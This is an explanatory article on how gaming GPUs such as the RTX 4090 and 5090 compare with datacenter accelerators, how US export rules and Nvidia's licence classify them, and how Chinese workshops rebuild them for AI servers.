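# Consumer gaming GPUs repurposed as AI training hardware

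## What separates a gaming card from a datacenter accelerator

A gaming card is a graphics card sold to the public for playing video games on a personal computer. A datacenter accelerator is a processor built for artificial intelligence or scientific computing and sold for use in servers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells both. The two are similar enough that companies, especially in China, have bought gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 in bulk, fitted them with server coolers and sometimes more memory, and used them in server racks for AI work.

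A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on AI computing power, whether on chip output, stockpiles, cluster size or the size of a training run. A cap that exempted gamers' computers would intrude far less on ordinary life, but the exemption would need a workable definition of a consumer chip. Because the same silicon can be used for gaming or in a training cluster, it is uncertain whether a cap can use "consumer chip" as a category at all.

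### From die to card

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Its working part is the die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer on which a factory prints many copies of one design. The die sits on a circuit board that supplies power, connects to the rest of the computer and holds the video memory, which the die can read at a thousand gigabytes per second or more. The assembled board and a cooler make up a card. A manufacturer can change the board, memory and cooler without changing the die.

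GPUs were originally built to draw graphics. Games store a three-dimensional scene as triangles, and the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every corner by a matrix, a small grid of numbers, to show the scene from a given viewpoint. It then calculates a colour for every pixel. Because the corners and pixels hardly depend on one another, thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at the same time. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, suit the same hardware because, according to Nvidia, the vast majority of their computation is multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction, starting with its Volta generation.

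Gaming cards have Tensor Cores too, and games now rely on them. With DLSS, Nvidia's image software for games, the card renders part of the picture traditionally and a neural network fills in the rest. In its architecture paper for the RTX 50 series, Nvidia credits DLSS with generating the vast majority of pixels. Graphics work can also involve training. The neural radiance cache, which Nvidia describes in its paper on the workstation cards of the same generation, trains tiny networks on the live scene to estimate indirect light. Removing the AI arithmetic from gaming cards would therefore make games look or run worse, and a law that defined a consumer chip as one unable to train a neural network would exclude gaming cards.

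### Training, running and number formats

To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how much each weight (an adjustable number in the network) contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference, which is running the finished model, leaves the weights unchanged. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, using a rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. At its peak rate, a single RTX 5090 would need about 109 years for that, and an H100, Nvidia's 2022 datacenter accelerator, about 23. Real training runs below peak rate and would take even longer, so developers split the work among many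 chips, which must exchange results throughout the run.

Chips store decimal numbers in a fixed number of bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats save memory and allow more operations per second, but they are less precise. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 with fewer significant digits. FP8 has two versions, one with more bits for precision and the other with more for range, and both run at twice the rate of BF16 on the H100 (Nvidia, 2022). Training commonly uses FP32 accumulation, which means multiplying in BF16 and keeping the running total in FP32, because a total of thousands of small terms would lose too much to rounding in 16 bits.

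Published speeds also depend on whether they assume structured sparsity, a feature Nvidia (2020) introduced with its A100 datacenter accelerator. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip skips them and its nominal rate doubles. Nvidia's recipe was to train the full network and prune it afterwards, which helps inference. Nvidia described speeding up training this way without losing accuracy as "an active research area". Dense rates, which assume no skipping, are therefore a safer guide to training speed. The highest figure Nvidia gives for the RTX 5090, 3,352 trillion operations per second, assumes both FP4 and sparsity and is sixteen times the card's dense BF16 rate with FP32 accumulation.

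### One die, several products

AD102 is the largest die in Nvidia's Ada generation, which launched in 2022. The full design has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), identical blocks that each contain 128 ordinary arithmetic cores and four Tensor Cores. Nvidia's Ada architecture paper lists 128 active SMs in the RTX 4090 and 142 in the L40, a card for servers. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card for designers and engineers, also has 142, according to Nvidia's paper on its professional line. The next generation repeats the arrangement with a die called GB202, which has 192 SMs. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of them and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card 188. (Nvidia's text describes the PRO 6000 as having the full GB202, but its own table shows it four SMs short.)

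The missing SMs result from binning. Every wafer has microscopic flaws, and large dies such as AD102 (609 square millimetres) and GB202 (750 square millimetres) are more likely to contain one. Discarding every flawed die would waste much of the wafer, so the manufacturer tests each die, switches off the blocks that fail and sorts the dies by how many blocks still work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* attributed the lack of any product with a complete AD102 to yield, the share of good dies, and predicted that one would appear as yields improved.

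A company can also switch off working blocks. The RTX 6000D is a version of the PRO 6000 that Nvidia cut down for China to meet US export limits. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* lists 19,968 arithmetic cores for it. At 128 cores per SM, that makes 156 SMs, fewer than the RTX 5090 has. Expensive datacenter accelerators have disabled blocks too. The A100 runs 108 of the 128 SMs on its die, and the server-module version of the H100 runs 132 of 144.

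Binning accounts for little of the difference in AI speed between cards that share a die. The RTX 5090 has 90% of the PRO 6000's SMs and runs them at 92% of its clock speed, which should give it about 83% of the performance. For BF16 with FP32 accumulation, however, Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) and the PRO 6000 at 503.8, a ratio of 42%. These rates work out to 512 operations per SM per cycle on the gaming card and 1,024 on the workstation card, which accounts for the remaining factor of two. For FP16, another 16-bit format, Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 at 419 TFLOP/s when the running total also stays in 16 bits, as its SM count and clock speed would predict. The RTX 4090 and RTX 6000 Ada differ in the same way, at 165.2 and 364.2 TFLOP/s.

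The L40 is a server product, but it does not get the full rate. Nvidia's Ada paper lists it at 181 TFLOP/s, a tenth faster than the RTX 4090, with less memory bandwidth. Nvidia still recommends it for AI training on a single GPU. A card's speed depends on what Nvidia enables on that product, so neither the die nor the market label is a reliable guide. A cap that listed dies would cover gaming, workstation and server cards together, while listing product names would mean treating cards differently even when their silicon came from the same design.

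Published rates also sometimes change. Nvidia's Ada paper lists the RTX 4090 at 660.6 TFLOP/s for FP8 with FP32 accumulation, while its later RTX 50 paper lists the same card at 330.3. This discrepancy complicates any rule based on peak figures, including US export controls, which use them to calculate scores.

### Dies designed for servers

The A100, H100 and B200 use dies that Nvidia designed for datacenters. The H100's die has 80 billion transistors in 814 square millimetres, and the RTX 5090's GB202 die has 92.2 billion in 750, but the two use the space differently. Every SM on GB202 has a unit for ray tracing, the simulation of light paths, along with hardware for surface textures. Only two of the H100's 66 pairs of SMs can run graphics programs. Based on Nvidia's figures, the Tensor Cores in one H100 SM complete 4,096 dense BF16 operations per clock cycle with FP32 accumulation, eight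 times as many as those in an RTX 5090 SM.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, so the H100 processes them at about half its FP32 rate, while GB202 does so at one sixty-fourth of its own. But the RTX 5090 is faster in ordinary FP32 arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, with a peak of 104.8 TFLOP/s compared with 67 for the H100. Under a limit based on FP32 speed, the gaming card would therefore count as the more powerful chip.

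The B200 is even larger. Nvidia builds its datacenter Blackwell GPUs from two dies, each about as large as chip-printing equipment allows. The dies are joined by a 10-terabyte-per-second link and together hold 208 billion transistors. Nvidia also uses the name Blackwell for its RTX 50 gaming cards, so a rule that identified chips by generation name would cover two quite different kinds of chip.

### The specifications side by side

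The table gives dense BF16 rates with FP32 accumulation. The RTX figures come from Nvidia's architecture papers, and the 80 GB A100 figures from Nvidia's datasheet. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists only the rate with sparsity, 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the table shows half of that. The B200 row comes from two technical overviews, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* and *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture*, and is less certain than the others. Interconnect figures are the sum of both directions.

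| Product | Dense BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 24 GB GDDR6X | 1,008 GB/s | PCIe Gen 4, 64 GB/s | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s | 575 W |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 503.8 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s | 600 W |
| A100 (80 GB, server module) | 312 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2,039 GB/s | NVLink, 600 GB/s | 400 W |
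| H100 (server module) | 989 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 | 192 GB HBM3e | 8,000 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

One H100 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as 4.7 RTX 5090s or 6 RTX 4090s. Either group of gaming cards would draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

Price favors gaming cards, which cost far less than workstation cards with the same die. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives the RTX 5090's launch price as $1,999. Club386 found the RTX 6000D on sale in complete two-card computers for around $26,000.

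### Memory and links

Gaming cards use GDDR memory, which comes as separate chips soldered to the board around the processor. Datacenter accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. In both cases, bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. The RTX 5090 has 512 lines running at 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second. The H100 has ten 512-bit memory controllers, or 5,120 lines, and reaches 3,350 gigabytes per second with each line running at only about 5 gigabits per second. Thousands of wires are hard to fit between separate chips on a board, so HBM requires more elaborate packaging. HBM is also scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage, which began in 2025, will last at least until the end of 2027.

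GDDR is less of a handicap than its bandwidth figures suggest. Patel and Singh use the roofline model, a standard test that divides a chip's peak rate by its memory bandwidth to find how many operations it must perform on each byte it reads to avoid being limited by memory. For dense BF16, the RTX 5090 needs about 117, the RTX 4090 about 164 and the H100 about 295. The RTX 5090's memory keeps up more easily than the H100's because the chip's peak rate is so much lower.

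A language model generates text one token at a time. For a single user, the chip must read all the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. LLaMA-3 8B takes up 16 GB in a 16-bit format, which limits an RTX 5090 to about 112 tokens per second and an H100 to about 209. The H100 is 4.7 times as fast as the 5090 at arithmetic, but its limit here is less than twice as high. Compared with datacenter accelerators, gaming cards are therefore better at running models than at training them, provided the model fits in memory.

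A language model often does not fit in a gaming card's memory. Besides its weights, the model keeps a working record of the text so far, called the key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes 17.2 GB for LLaMA-3 8B at a length of 128,000 tokens. With the weights, the total is 33.2 GB, just over what an RTX 5090 holds. The 70-billion-weight version needs 140 GB for its weights alone, which requires five RTX 5090s or two H100s but fits on one B200 with memory left over. Training needs even more memory because the chip must also store the corrections to the weights.

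A card's memory capacity is partly a board design choice. The RTX PRO 6000 has three times the memory of the RTX 5090 on a bus of the same width. The RTX 6000D that Club386 described has memory chips on both sides of the board, with two chips sharing each channel. This arrangement, called clamshell memory, adds capacity without changing bandwidth.

Links between chips are harder to change. The gaming cards connect through PCIe, the general-purpose slot in ordinary computers. Nvidia's datacenter accelerators also have NVLink, a dedicated connection that gives each H100 seven times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen 5 and fourteen times that of the Gen 4 slot on an RTX 4090. Nvidia designed NVLink to join up to 256 H100s through external switches. Interconnect distinguishes the A100, H100 and B200 from the other cards more clearly than any other column in the table. The RTX PRO 6000 lacks NVLink, as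 the gaming cards do, despite its large memory and high speed.

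## How contracts and export rules define a consumer card

A rule can define a consumer card by the market it is sold to, by its performance or by how its owner uses it. These tests can classify the same card differently. An RTX 4090 in a server rack is a datacenter chip in use, though it is marketed as a consumer product, and since 2023 the US government has considered it too fast to export freely to China. Nvidia's driver licence goes by how the card is used. The US export rules combine performance with intended market, and Nvidia has designed several cards to score just below their limits.

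### The GeForce driver licence

A graphics card needs a driver, the software through which other programs control it. Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the driver, so it can set conditions on the driver's use. At the end of 2017 it added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan gaming cards, under which the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment, except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* dates the change to 30 November, but a copy of the licence cached on 31 December still lacked the clause, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). Morris (2018) writes in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* that the exception mainly benefited companies mining cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum.

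Nvidia told The Register that it had not designed these cards for the heat, crowding and round-the-clock operation of a datacenter. It also had a commercial reason to keep them out of datacenters. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 at the time, while the V100, Nvidia's datacenter accelerator, cost more than $9,000. The V100 was about twenty times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, but an IT specialist at a medical research facility told the outlet that much research data did not need that precision. The blockchain exception weakens Nvidia's engineering argument, because cryptocurrency miners also packed cards together and ran them day and night.

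The licence does not define "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition, an Nvidia spokesperson said that there are many types, typically "larger-scale deployments, often in multi-server racks", that give many users access to always-on GPUs. Nvidia added that it did not intend to stop researchers from using gaming cards below that scale. This cleared a university with a few machines but not a cloud company with thousands, and Nvidia did not specify a cutoff between them.

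The version of the licence dated 25 February 2025 is stricter because Nvidia dropped the blockchain exception, though it still does not define "datacenter". As in the older licence, customers may use GeForce software only with GeForce or Titan hardware that they own, and may not use the software to provide commercial hosting services. This rules out businesses that rent out gaming cards over the internet.

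The datacenter clause applies only to the software. In the older GeForce licence, Nvidia stated that the agreement does not cover the sale of the hardware. A company can therefore buy thousands of gaming cards and move their dies to new boards without breaching the clause. The clause applies once the company runs Nvidia's driver on them in a datacenter. A breach ends the licence automatically and obliges the user to destroy all copies of the software, but Nvidia has to discover the breach and decide to act on it. In 2018, Nvidia said it usually responded to unlicensed use by talking with the user about the reasons for it.

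A rule based on use lets gamers own cards of any speed, but enforcing it requires knowing what buyers do with the cards. Export officials mostly see a product before its buyer has used it, so the US government began with features listed on a specification sheet.

### The 2022 test of speed and links

The United States introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800, and its links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out, not counting traffic to its own memory.

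Both limits closely matched the A100's specifications. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection carries exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, scored higher than the A100 on arithmetic, but its PCIe connection carries only 64 gigabytes per second, so exporters could ship it freely.

The link condition separated gaming cards from datacenter accelerators without mentioning games or consumers. It was also easy to design around. Nvidia made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second but most of their value for AI intact. A year later the bureau wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled, and it removed the link condition.

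### Total Processing Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, scores chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers' published rates usually include both operations, so an exporter can multiply the published rate by the bit length.

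The bureau requires the dense rate, which gives no credit for skipped zeros. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, regardless of the precision of the running total. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Nvidia's Ada paper lists the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,285 (660.6 × 8). Nvidia's later paper halves that rate when the running total uses 32 bits, but the TPP does not change because the card also performs 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second with a 16-bit running total, and 330.3 × 16 is again 5,285. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion operations per second in the same 16-bit mode, for a TPP of 6,704. Halving its advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second to remove sparsity, then multiplying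 by 4 bits, gives the same TPP.

TPP overstates gaming cards' performance as training hardware. The RTX 4090's TPP is 6% higher than the A100's. But in BF16 with a 32-bit running total, the mode that training commonly uses, the RTX 4090 has just over half the A100's speed, because Nvidia halves that rate on gaming cards. Counting only that mode would give the RTX 4090 a TPP of 2,643 and the RTX 5090 a TPP of 3,352.

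### Performance density and intended market

The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Only dies made with non-planar transistors count towards the area. The bureau explained that the measure prevents buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller datacenter chips that together are equally powerful, to get around the limit on each chip. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, just above the upper limit of 5.92.

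Gaming cards are dense too, because Nvidia makes them with similar technology. Density limits alone would have covered many of them, so the bureau exempted chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided their TPP is below 4,800. It wrote that it did not want the expanded controls to cover more and more non-datacenter chips over time. The table shows how the categories work for exports to China. 3A090 is the entry for these chips on the US control list, and under the notification route, exporters give the government advance notice instead of applying for a licence.

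| Chip's score | Designed or marketed for datacenters | Neither designed nor marketed for datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a: licence needed | 3A090.a: notification route open |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | 3A090.a: licence needed | Outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4,800 |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b: notification route open | Outside 3A090 |
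| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b: notification route open | Outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4,800 |

The label matters most for products that share a die. The L40 server card uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090. It performs 181 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,896 and a density of 4.8 and places it in 3A090.b. A gaming card with the same die could have a TPP of 4,700, over 60% higher, and still fall outside 3A090.

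The exemption also weakens the density limit, which was meant to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 limit by using many less powerful chips. They can still do this with gaming cards, to which only the 4,800 limit applies. The bureau seems to have recognised that its categories were rough, since it asked the public how to refine the parameters for chips that would not raise concerns about training large AI systems.

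A chip loses the exemption if it is either designed or marketed for datacenters, so a card designed for games loses it if the maker advertises the card for servers. The evidence comes largely from the maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance asks exporters for a data sheet or other document that shows whether the product is meant for datacenters or consumers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the tests to more than 900 AI chip products and likewise relied on published sources for each chip's intended market. A maker can influence how its chip's market is classified by changing its brochures, but it can't change the chip's TPP without changing the product.

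### The notification exception

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more may still be eligible for export to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The bureau introduced NAC under a heading about "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips), but the exception also covers the weaker datacenter chips in 3A090.b. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 qualified for it under the 2023 text.

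To use the exception for China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale. If they raise no objection, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship. If they object, the exporter needs a licence. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for such licences. The exception never covers military users or purposes.

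The exception was created for consumer chips, but its notification procedure is awkward for ordinary consumer sales and better suited to a company buying in bulk. Under the bureau's guidance, each notification may name only one end user, and no distributor may be a party to it. Card makers usually sell gaming cards through distributors and retailers to many buyers whose names they do not know in advance.

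The bureau does not require another notification when a notified card changes hands within China, although the ban on military use still applies. A workshop that bought such a card second-hand and rebuilt it for a server would not have to tell the bureau.

The press generally treated the 2023 rule as a ban on the RTX 4090. Thubron reported in *Chinese companies are turning banned RTX 4090 cards into AI products* that Chinese companies bought thousands of the cards before the rule took effect. Nvidia responded by making a slightly slower consumer card that needed no notification.

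### Cards designed to fit the limit

The slower card was the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia released for China around the end of 2023. It has 114 active SMs, compared with 128 in the RTX 4090. At the same clock speed of 2.52 gigahertz, that lowers the 16-bit rate from 330.3 to 294.2 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 294.2 by 16 gives 4,707, which is 2% below the limit.

For the RTX 5090 D of January 2025, Nvidia kept all 170 SMs of the RTX 5090 and lowered only the speed of AI arithmetic. It advertised 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, down from 3,352. The export rules exclude the doubling from sparsity and multiply the remaining half by 4 bits, which gives the card a score of 4,750, 1% below the limit of 4,800. Gamers lost less performance this way than from the removal of SMs, which also do ordinary graphics work.

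| Card | TPP | Density | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Every card in the table exceeds the density limit of 5.92. If Nvidia marketed any of the D cards for datacenters, it would need a licence to send them to China.

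A bulk buyer can also offset the reductions by buying one extra card for every eight. Nine RTX 4090 Ds have a combined TPP of 42,363, slightly more than the 42,278 of eight RTX 4090s. The buyer has to pay for, power and connect the extra card, but the rule does not limit the number of cards in a shipment or a building.

### Memory bandwidth as a second limit

Nvidia also designed a datacenter accelerator, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, 1% below the 2,400 limit for datacenter chips of its density. But its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's, which made it much better at running language models than one would expect from its TPP.

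In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing, but the government did not publish a new rule, so outsiders learned the working limit mainly from the press. Reuters reported it as 1.4 terabytes per second, far below the H20's own figure.

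At 1,792 gigabytes per second, the RTX 5090 D exceeded that limit even though its TPP complied. In August 2025, Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 384 data lines to memory instead of 512. Each line carries 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Each memory chip on these cards holds 2 gigabytes and uses 32 data lines, so having fewer lines also reduced the number of chips from sixteen to twelve and the total memory from 32 gigabytes to 24.

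Nvidia could have met the bandwidth limit without reducing memory by keeping all sixteen chips and running them more slowly. Its RTX Pro 5500 workstation card, released in September 2026, has 84 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026). TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* notes that it has the same number of SMs as the RTX 5090. Its list price is $17,999, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes it as compliant with the export rules. The limits on arithmetic and bandwidth do not restrict memory capacity, which determines which models fit on a card.

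Compliance can be hard to check from the outside, as with the RTX 6000D, the earlier professional card for China. Club386 found that it had 28 memory chips in a design with room for 32, and 448 data lines instead of the RTX PRO 6000's 512. Club386 gave its bandwidth as 1,570 gigabytes per second, the full-speed figure for 448 lines, which would exceed the reported limit. Reuters gave 1,398, just below the limit. If Reuters was right, Nvidia must also have slowed the memory.

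The RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of about 8,060. The 6000D has fewer cores, which lowers its ordinary arithmetic rate from 126 trillion operations per second to 97, according to Club386. If its TPP fell in proportion, it would be about 6,200, still well over the limit. Nvidia must therefore have lowered the speed of AI arithmetic separately if the card was to go to China without a licence. Detecting that reduction requires a speed test, whereas missing memory chips are visible in a teardown.

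### US law at the end of 2026

The US rules have changed repeatedly since 2023, and not always towards stricter control. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its controls on chips in 3A090.a as part of a framework for the worldwide spread of advanced AI. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the law firm Baker McKenzie's analysis of the next major change, the framework had still not been formally rescinded and remained in the regulations.

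The rules changed again in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported to China and Macau that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200 datacenter accelerator, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The RTX 5090 is also well below both limits, so on these figures an exporter could apply to ship it from the United States.

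The conditions make that route impractical for ordinary gaming sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product first, and requires the Chinese purchaser to have export compliance procedures that include customer screening. The easing also applies only to exports from the United States. Exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so a card sent directly from a factory elsewhere in Asia would not benefit.

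As a result, the United States oddly restricts some gaming cards more tightly than the more powerful H200. Approved Chinese customers can buy the H200 under licence, although it has about three times the TPP of an RTX 4090 and fast links for joining many chips. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) still listed the RTX 5090 in June among the products that the United States bars from China. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) reported that a US smuggling prosecution names both gaming cards.

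Restrictions also depend increasingly on the customer. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer's office is in another country (Tolomia, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has gone further by contract, imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad.

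### Chinese restrictions on Nvidia cards

Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying cards that US law allows. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, called some US graphics products a security risk and sought answers about possible backdoors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D. These companies were the main customers for the card, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules.

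Mujtaba describes the wider policy as domestic-first, with the government pressing technology companies to use Chinese AI chips from makers such as Huawei. The policy has also affected datacenter accelerators. In December 2025, soon after President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the chip. Roy (2026) recalled the remark in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when the US rule changed in January.

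It is less clear whether China has barred a gaming card outright. Wccftech, the hardware site Mujtaba writes for, reported in 2026 that the authorities were refusing import permits for the RTX 5090 D V2. Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, reported from a trade show in June that Colorful, which makes Nvidia gaming cards, denied there had been any such decision and said it was still making and selling the card. Colorful has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but it would also know whether it was still selling the card. Pressure on technology companies to buy Chinese chips has not ended their interest in Nvidia's workstation cards either. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered three million RTX Pro 5500s.

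## How a gaming card is rebuilt for a server

A gaming card can run AI software without any changes, as Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* noted in November 2023, in an early report of Chinese factories taking the cards apart. The factories wanted to change the card's shape, because a retail RTX 4090 is too bulky for a crowded server and its cooler works best when the card has a case to itself. Later workshops moved the GPU die to a different board, which solved both this problem and the card's shortage of memory for AI models.

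### Size and cooling

Most retail RTX 4090s have a large heatsink with two or three fans, which blow air through the metal fins and into the computer case. In a desktop, other fans then clear the warm air. Each card gives off up to 450 watts of heat, and in a row of them, each would take in air that its neighbour had just heated. The heatsinks also make the cards thick. According to Tom's Hardware, some models cover four expansion slots, the positions where cards plug into a computer, so eight of them would take up the space of 32 slots.

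A blower cooler has a single radial fan that drives air along the card and out of one end. It takes up only two slots, so four or more cards can sit side by side in a machine. Its main drawback is noise, because the small fan has to spin fast to force enough air through a narrow channel. A blower also cools a card on its own less well than ordinary fans do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

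MSI, Manli and AFOX had already sold RTX 4090s with blower coolers, but these were scarce even before the 2023 US restrictions and almost impossible to find in China afterwards. Ordinary gaming models were a more plentiful source of cards to rebuild.

### From one board to another

The 2023 report relied on a user of Baidu's Tieba forums who had visited one of the factories. Workers there removed the AD102 dies and memory chips from RTX 4090s and soldered them to new boards with blower coolers. TechPowerUp described the board as a Chinese-made "reference" design. Photographs showed pallets of cards from Gainward, Palit and other brands. Since each brand lays out its boards differently, a common board probably let the factory use one cooler design for all the cards. Neither report mentioned any added memory.

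A Chinese company has automated most of the work of converting RTX 5090s, according to Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090*, which describes a video of the company's production line. The company first tests each card to keep faulty dies off new boards. Machines then remove the GB202 die and the memory chips and solder them to a custom board. After fitting a blower, the company tests the card again, which can catch damage from the repeated heating, and packs it for shipping.

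The new board has its power connector at the end of the card. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* says that this simplifies the cabling and reduces the risk of overheating, and that the GPU works exactly as before. Footage leaked in October 2026 suggests that workshops now convert thousands of cards a day, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026).

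Smaller shops work by hand. In Asia, Gamers Nexus filmed a complete memory upgrade at a repair shop and found other shops that salvage chips from dead boards and build working cards around them. A gaming card with a broken board can still supply a working GPU die, so a count of failed cards would overstate how much computing power had gone out of use.

Each conversion leaves behind a bare board and a large cooler. The factories in the 2023 report sold these second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

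### Clamshell memory

The AD102 die in an RTX 4090 connects to memory through 384 data lines. Each memory chip normally uses 32 of them, so the board holds 12 chips of 2 GB each, for a total of 24 GB. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* notes that 2 GB was the largest chip size available for GDDR6X, the memory these cards use. A workshop therefore could not double the total by fitting larger chips, and the retail board had no room for additional ones.

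The solution is clamshell memory, as on the RTX 6000D, with each front chip sharing its 32 lines with a chip on the back. For the RTX 4090, the sums are:

Capacity = 24 chips × 2 GB = 48 GB

Bandwidth = 384 lines × 21 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 1,008 GB/s

The rebuilt card can hold a model twice as large, but it reads its memory no faster. For a single user, a model that filled 24 GB could generate at most about 42 tokens per second, and one that filled 48 GB about 21. The added memory also helps with training.

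The AD102 die already supports memory on both sides of a board. Nvidia sells it in that configuration, with 48 GB, as the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card.

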